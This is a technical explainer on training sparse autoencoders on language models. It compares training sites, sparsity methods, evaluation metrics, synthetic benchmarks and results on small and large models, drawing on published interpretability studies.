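# Training sparse autoencoders on small and large language models: how the model's size and the training site change the work

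## What a sparse autoencoder is and where in a transformer it is trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the activations of a larger network and rewrites them as a short weighted sum of learned directions. An activation is a list of numbers that represents the larger network's state at one point as it processes text. Researchers train SAEs on language models because these numbers are hard to interpret individually. They hope that each learned direction will represent something a person can recognise, such as a language, a famous bridge or an error in code. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation.

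Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose a model and a place inside it to read activations from. Choosing the place requires knowing how a language model is built.

### The path through a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks, and each block has two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither sublayer overwrites the residual stream: each computes something from it and adds the result back. If h is the residual stream that enters a block, then, leaving out the normalisation steps,

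h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, apply this rule to the whole stack: after any block, the residual stream equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of every attention and MLP sublayer up to that point.

Both sublayers have intermediate steps where one can also read activations. Attention consists of several heads, each of which takes its own weighted average over token positions. A last matrix, the output projection, maps the heads' results back to the width of the residual stream. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, which usually leads into a much wider space, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry there, and comes back through a second matrix. That gives five reading points in a block:

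| Reading point | What the vector holds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, before the output projection | the results of all heads, side by side | number of heads × width of one head |
| Attention output | what attention adds to the residual stream | same as the residual stream |
| MLP hidden activations | the MLP's neurons, between its two matrices | usually much larger than the residual stream |
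| MLP output | what the MLP adds to the residual stream | same as the residual stream |
| Residual stream after the block | the embedding plus everything added so far | the model's basic width |

Most work since 2024 uses three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The term "attention SAE" covers more than one location. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) concatenated the heads' outputs before the output projection and trained one SAE on the result, while *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained on the output of the attention layer. The residual stream differs more from the other two sites. It holds accumulated information, while the attention and MLP outputs show what single components contribute, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey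 of 138 studies.

### Superposition

Interpreting an MLP's hidden activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to be interpretable, because no operation in the model singles out those axes, so a meaningful direction may lie at any angle to them.

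The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the model itself represents. A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions overlap, and reading one picks up a little of the others. This does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any one token. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small networks, with features arranged in regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. They thought it "very unclear" how much would carry over to real networks.

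How the features are read back also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that a single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features if it has to recover any combination of them. A nonlinear map, such as an SAE's encoder, can suppress the interference between features when it is rare and small, but this shrinks the true values somewhat.

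For large models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, presented it as one hypothesised cause of mixed neurons, and Bricken and colleagues found a case in which mixing lowers the loss without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, it identifies the next token a quarter of the time and leaves three equally likely tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two features, there are always two equally likely tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron. Mixed neurons are thus weak evidence for superposition. Readable SAE directions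 are also weak evidence, because Barez and colleagues note that they can appear without it.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer, normally wider than its input. Let x be an activation with n entries, and let the SAE have m hidden units. The encoder and the decoder are

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where E and D are matrices, b and c are bias vectors, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of f at zero. A hidden unit together with its column of D is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but Lieberum and colleagues keep the two words apart, and with reason: whether a given latent matches anything the model represents is an open question each time. The number m is the dictionary width, and m/n is the expansion factor.

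Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a large collection of activations, often billions, to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, which some designs omit, is a sparsity penalty S with weight λ. Without any pressure towards sparsity, training the autoencoder would be pointless, because a wide enough hidden layer can copy its input.

Older methods for this problem, known as dictionary learning, search for the best f separately for every x. An SAE computes f in a single pass, which makes it practical to process billions of activations. Bricken and colleagues also considered the SAE's limited power an advantage. Exact recovery of sparse codes is NP-hard, and a stronger algorithm might extract structure that the language model cannot use. An encoder that resembles an MLP layer should be about as powerful as the layers that use the activations. However,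 Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one encoder for all inputs can miss the best code for a particular input.

Four ways of enforcing sparsity account for most published SAEs.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the original recipe, sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest. The penalty falls on the size of the values as well as their number, so active latents come out too small. It also requires decoder columns of fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink f, enlarge D and lower the penalty for nothing.
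- TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the others to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it because it needs no penalty and k fixes the sparsity directly.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same budget to a whole batch, keeping the B × k largest values across B tokens, so that one token can use more latents than another. After training, one fixed threshold takes the place of the comparison within the batch.
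- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent its own learned threshold, with values below it going to zero and values above it staying as they are. The penalty counts active latents. Since a count jumps instead of changing smoothly, training estimates the threshold's gradient from values that land close to it.

At equal sparsity, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs activations better than ReLU with an L1 penalty. The ranking among TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU is less settled. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU on every measure they used on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Small. On Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, BatchTopK still reconstructed activations better, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest setting, k = 16.

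### Three measures and a small example

Papers describe a trained SAE mainly by three numbers. Write E[·] for an average over tokens and μ for the mean activation.

L0 = E[number of nonzero entries of f]

FVU = E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − μ‖²]

delta loss = (model's loss with x̂ in place of x) − (model's loss with x)

L0 measures sparsity. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the mean. Delta loss measures how much worse the language model's next-token predictions become when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations at the chosen site. Errors of equal size count equally in FVU, but they can affect delta loss differently, depending on how sensitive the later layers are to them.

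Suppose x = (2, 0.3, 1), and an SAE has five latents with directions

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1), d₄ = (−0.6, −0.8, 0), d₅ = (0, −0.6, −0.8).

Each direction has length 1, and five directions in three dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with all biases at zero. Then Ex lists the dot product of x with each direction: (2, 0.3, 1, −1.44, −0.98). TopK with k = 2 keeps the first and third values, so f = (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) and

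x̂ = 2d₁ + 1d₃ = (2, 0, 1).

Two latents are active, and the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. If the mean activation is (1, 0.3, 0), the squared distance from x to the mean is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the unexplained share for this token is 0.09/2, or 4.5%.

JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 gives the same answer, but an L1 penalty shrinks the values. With λ = 0.6, the penalised loss is lowest at f = (1.7, 0, 0.7, 0, 0), so all three entries of x̂ are off by 0.3. The squared error is 0.27, three times as large for the same two latents. The later designs avoid this shrinkage. BatchTopK might also have kept the latent with value 0.3 and reconstructed x perfectly, if another token in the batch had needed only one latent.

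He et al. compute explained variance with ‖x‖² in the denominator instead of the squared distance from the mean. In the example, this lowers the unexplained share from 4.5% to 0.09/5.09, about 1.8%, with no change in the SAE. Averaged over a dataset, ‖x‖² is never smaller than the squared distance from the mean, because it equals the variance plus ‖μ‖².

Changes in the model's loss are also hard to judge on their own. Some earlier papers reported the share of loss that an SAE recovers, relative to replacing the activation with zeros. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure, but GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. A good trade-off between error and sparsity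 is also not the goal in itself. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly, with one latent for every possible activation, and explain nothing.

### From one layer to whole models

In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on the hidden activations of the MLP in a one-layer transformer. In May 2024 Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method also worked on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Until then it was unclear whether it would. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents and were trained on the residual stream at the middle layer. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, soon trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. Both large-model projects covered one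 site at one layer. Later that year Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, released SAEs for three sites at every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and He and colleagues covered every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the coverage to five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

Between 2023 and 2024, the leading work moved from a one-layer model to a production-scale one, and from training SAEs inside an MLP to training them on the residual stream. The two changes were connected. Templeton and colleagues picked the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the MLP layer, so an SAE takes less compute to train there, which matters more when the model is large. They also hoped to reduce the problem that a feature may be spread over the outputs of several layers, which the residual stream adds together.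 A one-layer model cannot have this problem. Any difference in behavior between the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and those on the one-layer model could come from the site, the model's size, the dictionary width or the training data, since all four changed.

The open suites allow comparisons between training sites in the same model, or between model sizes at the same site. Lieberum and colleagues trained on three sites at the same layers of the same models, and McDougall and colleagues repeated those sites across a hundredfold range of model sizes. A comparison between the smaller Gemma 2 model and the nine-billion-parameter one can match the number of latents or the expansion factor, but not both, because their residual streams differ in width. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is 7.1 times as wide as the residual stream of the smaller model and 4.6 times as wide as that of the larger.

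## Training on toy models and small language models

Nobody has a complete list of the features a language model represents, so researchers cannot check an SAE's latents against one. Toy models allow this check because the researcher chooses the feature directions. The researcher adds up a few directions at a time to make artificial activations, then trains an SAE on them. The SAE's decoder should contain the original directions, but often it does not, even when the SAE reconstructs the activations well.

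### Two features in one latent

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, studied a case close to the smallest possible. Each input contained one of two features x₁ and x₂ together with one of y₁ and y₂, much as an object has one shape and one colour. A toy network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends of one axis and y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on these two-dimensional activations with an L1 penalty mostly learned diagonal directions that stood for pairs, such as x₂ with y₁. When the two features in an input always had the same size, only one of five runs learned any of the original features.

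The penalty explains much of this. Let x₁ point along (1, 0) and y₁ along (0, 1), each with size 1, so the activation is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent per feature needs the values 1 and 1, which sum to 2. An SAE with a latent for the pair, pointing along (0.71, 0.71), needs one value of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a 29% smaller penalty. When a feature occurs alone, the pair latents give a larger penalty. Reconstructing (1, 0) takes a single value of 1 with its own latent, but two values of 0.71, which sum to 1.41, with latents along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

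The table gives the average sum of latent values for the three kinds of data in the experiment, assuming exact reconstruction and feature sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Inputs | One latent per feature | One latent per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always two features, equal in size | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Always two features, independent sizes | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One feature in 75% of inputs, two of independent sizes in the rest | 0.63 | 0.77 |

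A commenter on the post objected that the first dataset proves little because all its activations lie on the diagonals, which makes the pairs the natural description of the data. Anders agreed. The commenter also called the diagonals the data's principal components, but this is incorrect because the variance is the same in every direction. The difference is in the sum of the latent values.

The second dataset is better evidence, because single features and pairs both describe it well. The SAEs learned pairs at almost every setting, although pairs lower the penalty by only 6%. In the third dataset, the original features have the lower penalty. More SAEs learned them, but some still learned pairs, which the penalty cannot explain. Another commenter noticed that many of the SAEs had not reached the lowest value of their own loss, perhaps because training gets stuck easily with so few parameters.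 Anders and colleagues also tried penalising the cosine similarity between decoder directions, but this did not help, since the four diagonals are at the same angles to each other as the four original directions.

They expected the problem to fade with more features. Two sets of n features form n² pairs, so as n grows, each pair becomes rarer relative to the two features in it. Features that nearly always occur together would remain a problem.

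### Synthetic benchmarks with thousands of features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested recovery on a much larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common features fire on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on about one in 2,000. About 10,880 of the features form trees in which a child can fire only when its parent does, just as a golden retriever is always a dog. Features are also weakly correlated across trees, and about 34 are active at a time. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a real language model also has more features than an SAE has latents.

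For each latent, the benchmark finds the closest true feature and measures how well the latent's firing predicts it. The score, F1, combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). The highest score was about 0.88, from the Matryoshka SAE, in which nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the input alone. Logistic regression trained with the true labels scored 0.974 on the same activations, so a linear readout can find the features, but SAE training does not fully isolate them.

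Stronger correlations between features raised the variance explained and slightly lowered F1. This is the composed-features problem again, and it occurs here even though BatchTopK has no L1 penalty. With four times as many features as latents, an SAE can reduce its squared error by merging features that tend to occur together. Replacing L1 with a newer sparsity rule therefore does not remove the problem as long as the dictionary is too narrow.

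The benchmark also shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well without recovering the features. A matching pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance of any design but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its feature recovery got worse even though it explained more variance. They concluded that it was fitting the accidental overlaps between feature directions.

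A second synthetic test gave much worse results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version with common and rare features, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

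This setting is harder than SynthSAEBench in one respect. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, and with 20 features active the overlaps add up to noise nearly half as large as a typical feature, compared with about a fifth in SynthSAEBench. But difficulty does not fully explain the results. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, with their own hyperparameters and a different recovery score, and Matryoshka came last instead of first.

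TopK's lead may also be fragile. In an experiment with 128 features, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50. Rankings from synthetic data seem to depend heavily on the settings, but the gap between reconstruction and recovery appears in both studies.

### GPT-2 Small, layer by layer

GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (early 2024) released one SAE for each layer's residual stream. Each SAE had 24,576 latents (an expansion factor of 32) and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text with an L1 penalty.

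A run took about 3 hours. The previous week, an SAE with about 50,000 latents had taken 20 hours and a billion tokens, at a cost of perhaps $10. Bloom credited the improvement to three changes:

- ghost gradients, an extra loss term meant to bring latents that have stopped firing back into use;
- a learning rate that rises gradually at the start of training, which keeps more latents alive;
- starting the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations (the point with the smallest total distance to them), which seemed to prevent latents that fire all the time.

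Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, covered more of the same model by training SAEs on all 12 attention outputs and at 24 points in the residual stream, before each attention and each MLP sublayer. They used the same number of latents and learning rate as Bloom, and the same L1 coefficient for the residual stream. Training used a billion tokens and took 20 hours per SAE on one A100 GPU, or 720 GPU-hours for all 36 SAEs, compared with about 36 hours for Bloom's twelve.

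| Layer | Bloom: variance explained | Bloom: L0 | Bloom: model's loss with SAE | Ge and colleagues: variance explained | Ge and colleagues: L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 | 99.0% | 7 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 3.48 | 94.4% | 38 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 3.44 | 90.0% | 70 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 3.45 | 87.4% | 101 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 | 85.8% | 121 |

Ge and colleagues' figures are for the residual stream as it enters the block. Bloom's summary gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, but the full results list 12.24. Without an SAE, Bloom measured a loss of about 3.3, so the delta loss ranges from roughly 0.02 to 0.27.

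In both sets, SAEs trained on later layers use more latents per token (a higher L0) and still leave more variance unexplained. A reader of Bloom's post suggested that part of the rise in L0 comes from the training set-up. Residual stream activations grow with depth, and if an activation doubles in length, its squared error can quadruple while the L1 penalty only doubles. A fixed L1 coefficient therefore has a weaker effect on sparsity in later layers. But Ge and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training, and their L0 rose even more steeply, so growing activations cannot be the whole explanation. Later layers probably hold more for an SAE to describe, and Bloom suggests larger dictionaries for them in the training report.

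### What small models make easy

A single GPU can train SAEs on every layer of a small model, and a researcher can retrain the whole set after changing something. This quickly becomes harder as models grow, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Using Pythia, a family of open research models, they trained an SAE at every layer of models below 410 million parameters, every second layer at one billion, and every fourth layer at 6.9 billion. They varied the expansion factor and k only on the 160-million-parameter model.

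Training on synthetic data takes even less compute. An SAE on SynthSAEBench trains in 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could use five random seeds at each sparsity level.

Researchers still tend to test new designs on small models first. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tested a TopK SAE whose decoder directions each have only a few nonzero entries. The main experiments used layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents and 200,000 training tokens, 1/1,500 of the number Bloom used. The main trends also held on Pythia-160M, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. Training on so few tokens is reasonable for comparing how well two designs reconstruct activations, but much less suitable for studying rare features, because a feature that occurs once in a million tokens will probably be missing from the training set.

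### Where small models mislead

Soon after publishing, Bloom learned that an extra ReLU in the code for ghost gradients kept the method from working as intended. The SAEs were still good, and most of the later ones had no dead latents. Bloom's follow-up runs suggested that this was because the dictionary was narrower. Bloom had switched from about 50,000 latents to 25,000 around the same time, and a narrower dictionary leaves fewer latents dead. Anyone who had copied the recipe to a much wider SAE would have expected protection against dead latents that the code did not provide.

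A cut-off that works for a small dictionary can also fail for a much larger one. Ge and colleagues deleted latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million, because these often responded only to particular tokens in particular contexts. With 24,576 latents and an L0 of 60, the average latent fires on about one token in 400, so the cut-off removes only latents that fire far less often than average. With 16 million latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on about six tokens in a million. The same rule could delete much of this larger dictionary, including the rare features that are one reason to make it so wide.

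Small models may also give a poor idea of what SAEs can find. Many latents respond to only one token or a few. One of Bloom's examples, from layer 2 of GPT-2 Small, fires on the letter "c" when the tokeniser has split it from the rest of a word. Layer 10 has a latent for violence and conflict, so the model does have some broader features, but these examples are hand-picked. A weaker model probably has fewer abstract features to find, though none of these studies counts them. An SAE whose latents mainly respond to particular tokens can still score well on standard tests, as the experiments with random transformers show.

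### SAEs on transformers with random weights

If interpretable latents reflect what a model has learned, they should mostly disappear when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared trained models with three kinds of untrained ones:

- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
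- a model randomised in the same way, except that it kept its trained token embeddings.

In the negative control, fresh random noise replaced each token's embedding as input to the trained model, so the same token had a different input vector each time it appeared.

TopK SAEs were trained on the residual stream with k = 32 and an expansion factor of 64. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model described the text that activated the latent. The language model then saw text with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the description, and these judgements were used to score the latents. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues could use such scores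 to tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

One reason may be that a random network passes on the structure of its input. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse coefficients but new directions. Language is already sparse in this sense, since each position holds one token from a large vocabulary. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP could also make its input look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

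The reason the gap shrinks with size is less clear. At a fixed expansion factor, larger models get wider dictionaries, with 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary has room for a latent per token. But changing the expansion factor from 16 to 128 on Pythia-160M left the results much the same, which suggests that width is at most part of the explanation.

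Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models with another measure, which was how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not grow with depth, so their latents mostly stood for one or a few tokens. The claim is that average interpretability scores can fail to reflect this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

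The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork need not be sparse in the input.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with an expansion factor of 32 and 500 million tokens, and compared them with three restricted versions. The frozen-decoder version keeps the decoder's random starting directions. The soft-frozen-decoder version trains the decoder but keeps each direction's cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or higher. The frozen-encoder version keeps the encoder's random weights and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

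The table shows their results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. The probe columns give the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the one or five most relevant latents. In the editing test, the experimenter swaps latent values between two inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

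| SAE | Variance explained | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper describes the baselines as matching fully trained SAEs, which is fair only if one picks the best baseline separately for each test. The frozen decoder comes close with one-latent probes but does badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 with one-latent probes, and 20 of 30 in editing.

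The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to nearly any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. Training can therefore align a latent with a feature much more closely than chance would, while staying within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but their calculation doesn't account for this partial alignment.

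Interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so it is not very surprising that the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. The frozen-encoder baseline is a harder test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for latents with random encoder weights, so a few convincing examples of interpretable latents prove little.

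TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions came about as close to the fully trained SAE as the other designs' frozen versions did. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the near-perfect recovery was an artefact of the simplified data.

They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs, and later work supports that reading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, which includes these probes and the editing task. Two of its other metrics could get worse as an SAE trained, so an untrained SAE would score higher. Chanin also scored the same Gemma-2-2B SAE five times with different random seeds. A difference between two single scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.035 with one-latent probes, or 0.012 with five-latent probes.

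By that standard, the 0.029 gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder when using one latent could be noise in the test. With five latents, the fully trained SAE leads the three baselines by 0.05 to 0.13, at least four times the threshold.

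## MLP activations, MLP outputs and transcoders

Researchers use the name "MLP SAE" for three kinds of sparse dictionary. The first reconstructs an MLP's hidden activations, the second reconstructs the MLP's output, and the third, called a transcoder, predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Strictly speaking, a transcoder is not an autoencoder, because a transcoder's target differs from its input.

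The loose usage can occur within a single paper. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on hidden activations in a one-layer model but on MLP outputs in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B.

The choice affects how much compute training takes. In Gemma 2 2B, the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a total of 239,616 MLP neurons, which is 9,216 for each of the model's 26 layers, or four times the width of the residual stream.

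| Dictionary with 16,384 latents | Input | Target | Numbers needed per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP activations | 9,216 neurons | the same neurons | 9,216 | 302 million |
| SAE on MLP outputs | 2,304 output values | the same values | 2,304 | 75.5 million |
| Transcoder | 2,304 input values | 2,304 output values | 4,608 | 75.5 million |

The gap is even wider at an equal expansion factor. The hidden layer is four times as wide as the output, so an SAE there has four times as many latents, each with four times as many weights, or about 16 times as many parameters in total. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with an expansion factor of 100 on a hidden layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters.

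The options that need less compute lose some information. An SAE on MLP outputs describes what the MLP adds to the residual stream but not what caused it to do so. A transcoder describes both, because each latent has an input direction and an output direction. However, a transcoder replaces the MLP and can produce nearly the same outputs through a different computation.

### The one-layer study

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, hoping that long training would produce cleaner representations. They also trained a second copy from a different random seed.

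"Towards Monosemanticity" ran 40 million passages through its model, collected the MLP's hidden activations at 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. Each SAE trained on about 8 billion activations, each used only once. The narrowest dictionary had 512 latents, one per neuron, and the widest had 131,072, or 256 per neuron.

Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 latents. They excluded 168 that never fired on 100 million examples and another 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million. One of the researchers scored latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that responds to many things can look consistent if one sees only its strongest responses. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. In an automated test, Anthropic's model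 Claude used a description of each latent or neuron to pick out the tokens it makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. Fixing the latent at a high value made the model write Arabic script. No single neuron was equivalent to the latent. The latent's direction had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

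Similar latents appeared in the second transformer. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match there, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This is evidence that the latents don't depend only on one model's random initialization, although both models had the same architecture and training data.

Wider dictionaries divided broad latents into narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. The separate latent for digits makes sense because the tokeniser usually joins neighbouring digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is unlikely to be another digit.

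With the SAE's reconstruction in place, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides. The dictionary with 131,072 latents raised this to 94.5%. The model's only MLP is followed by a nearly linear step to the predictions, which made it unusually easy for the researchers to see which tokens each latent promotes. In a deep model, later layers can change a latent's effect before it reaches the output.

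### Why neurons have preferred axes

Neurons were a natural baseline for this study because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. This gives the hidden layer preferred axes, meaning that the result depends on the axes along which the nonlinearity acts. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If one first rotates the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

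The residual stream of a standard transformer need not have preferred axes, because rotating it can change every coordinate without changing the model's predictions. If we replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with RW, where R is a rotation, and every matrix V that reads from it with VRᵀ, then the stream h becomes Rh and each reading is VRᵀRh = Vh, as before. The usual normalisation before each sublayer does not prevent this, since rotation preserves a vector's length and the next matrix can absorb the learned scale of each coordinate.

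An MLP's second matrix maps its hidden neurons into the coordinates of the residual stream, so the MLP's outputs are no longer aligned with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest set of units that could make a verb agree with its subject when all other units were fixed at their average values. They needed about 100 times fewer hidden neurons than MLP output coordinates. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results, which is comparable to SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had often used output coordinates as the "neuron" baseline, which exaggerated the advantage of SAEs over neurons.

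A feature can still be spread across many neurons despite the preferred axes. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a one-layer model with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single neuron accounted well for only 4% of the decoder directions, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread across more neurons.

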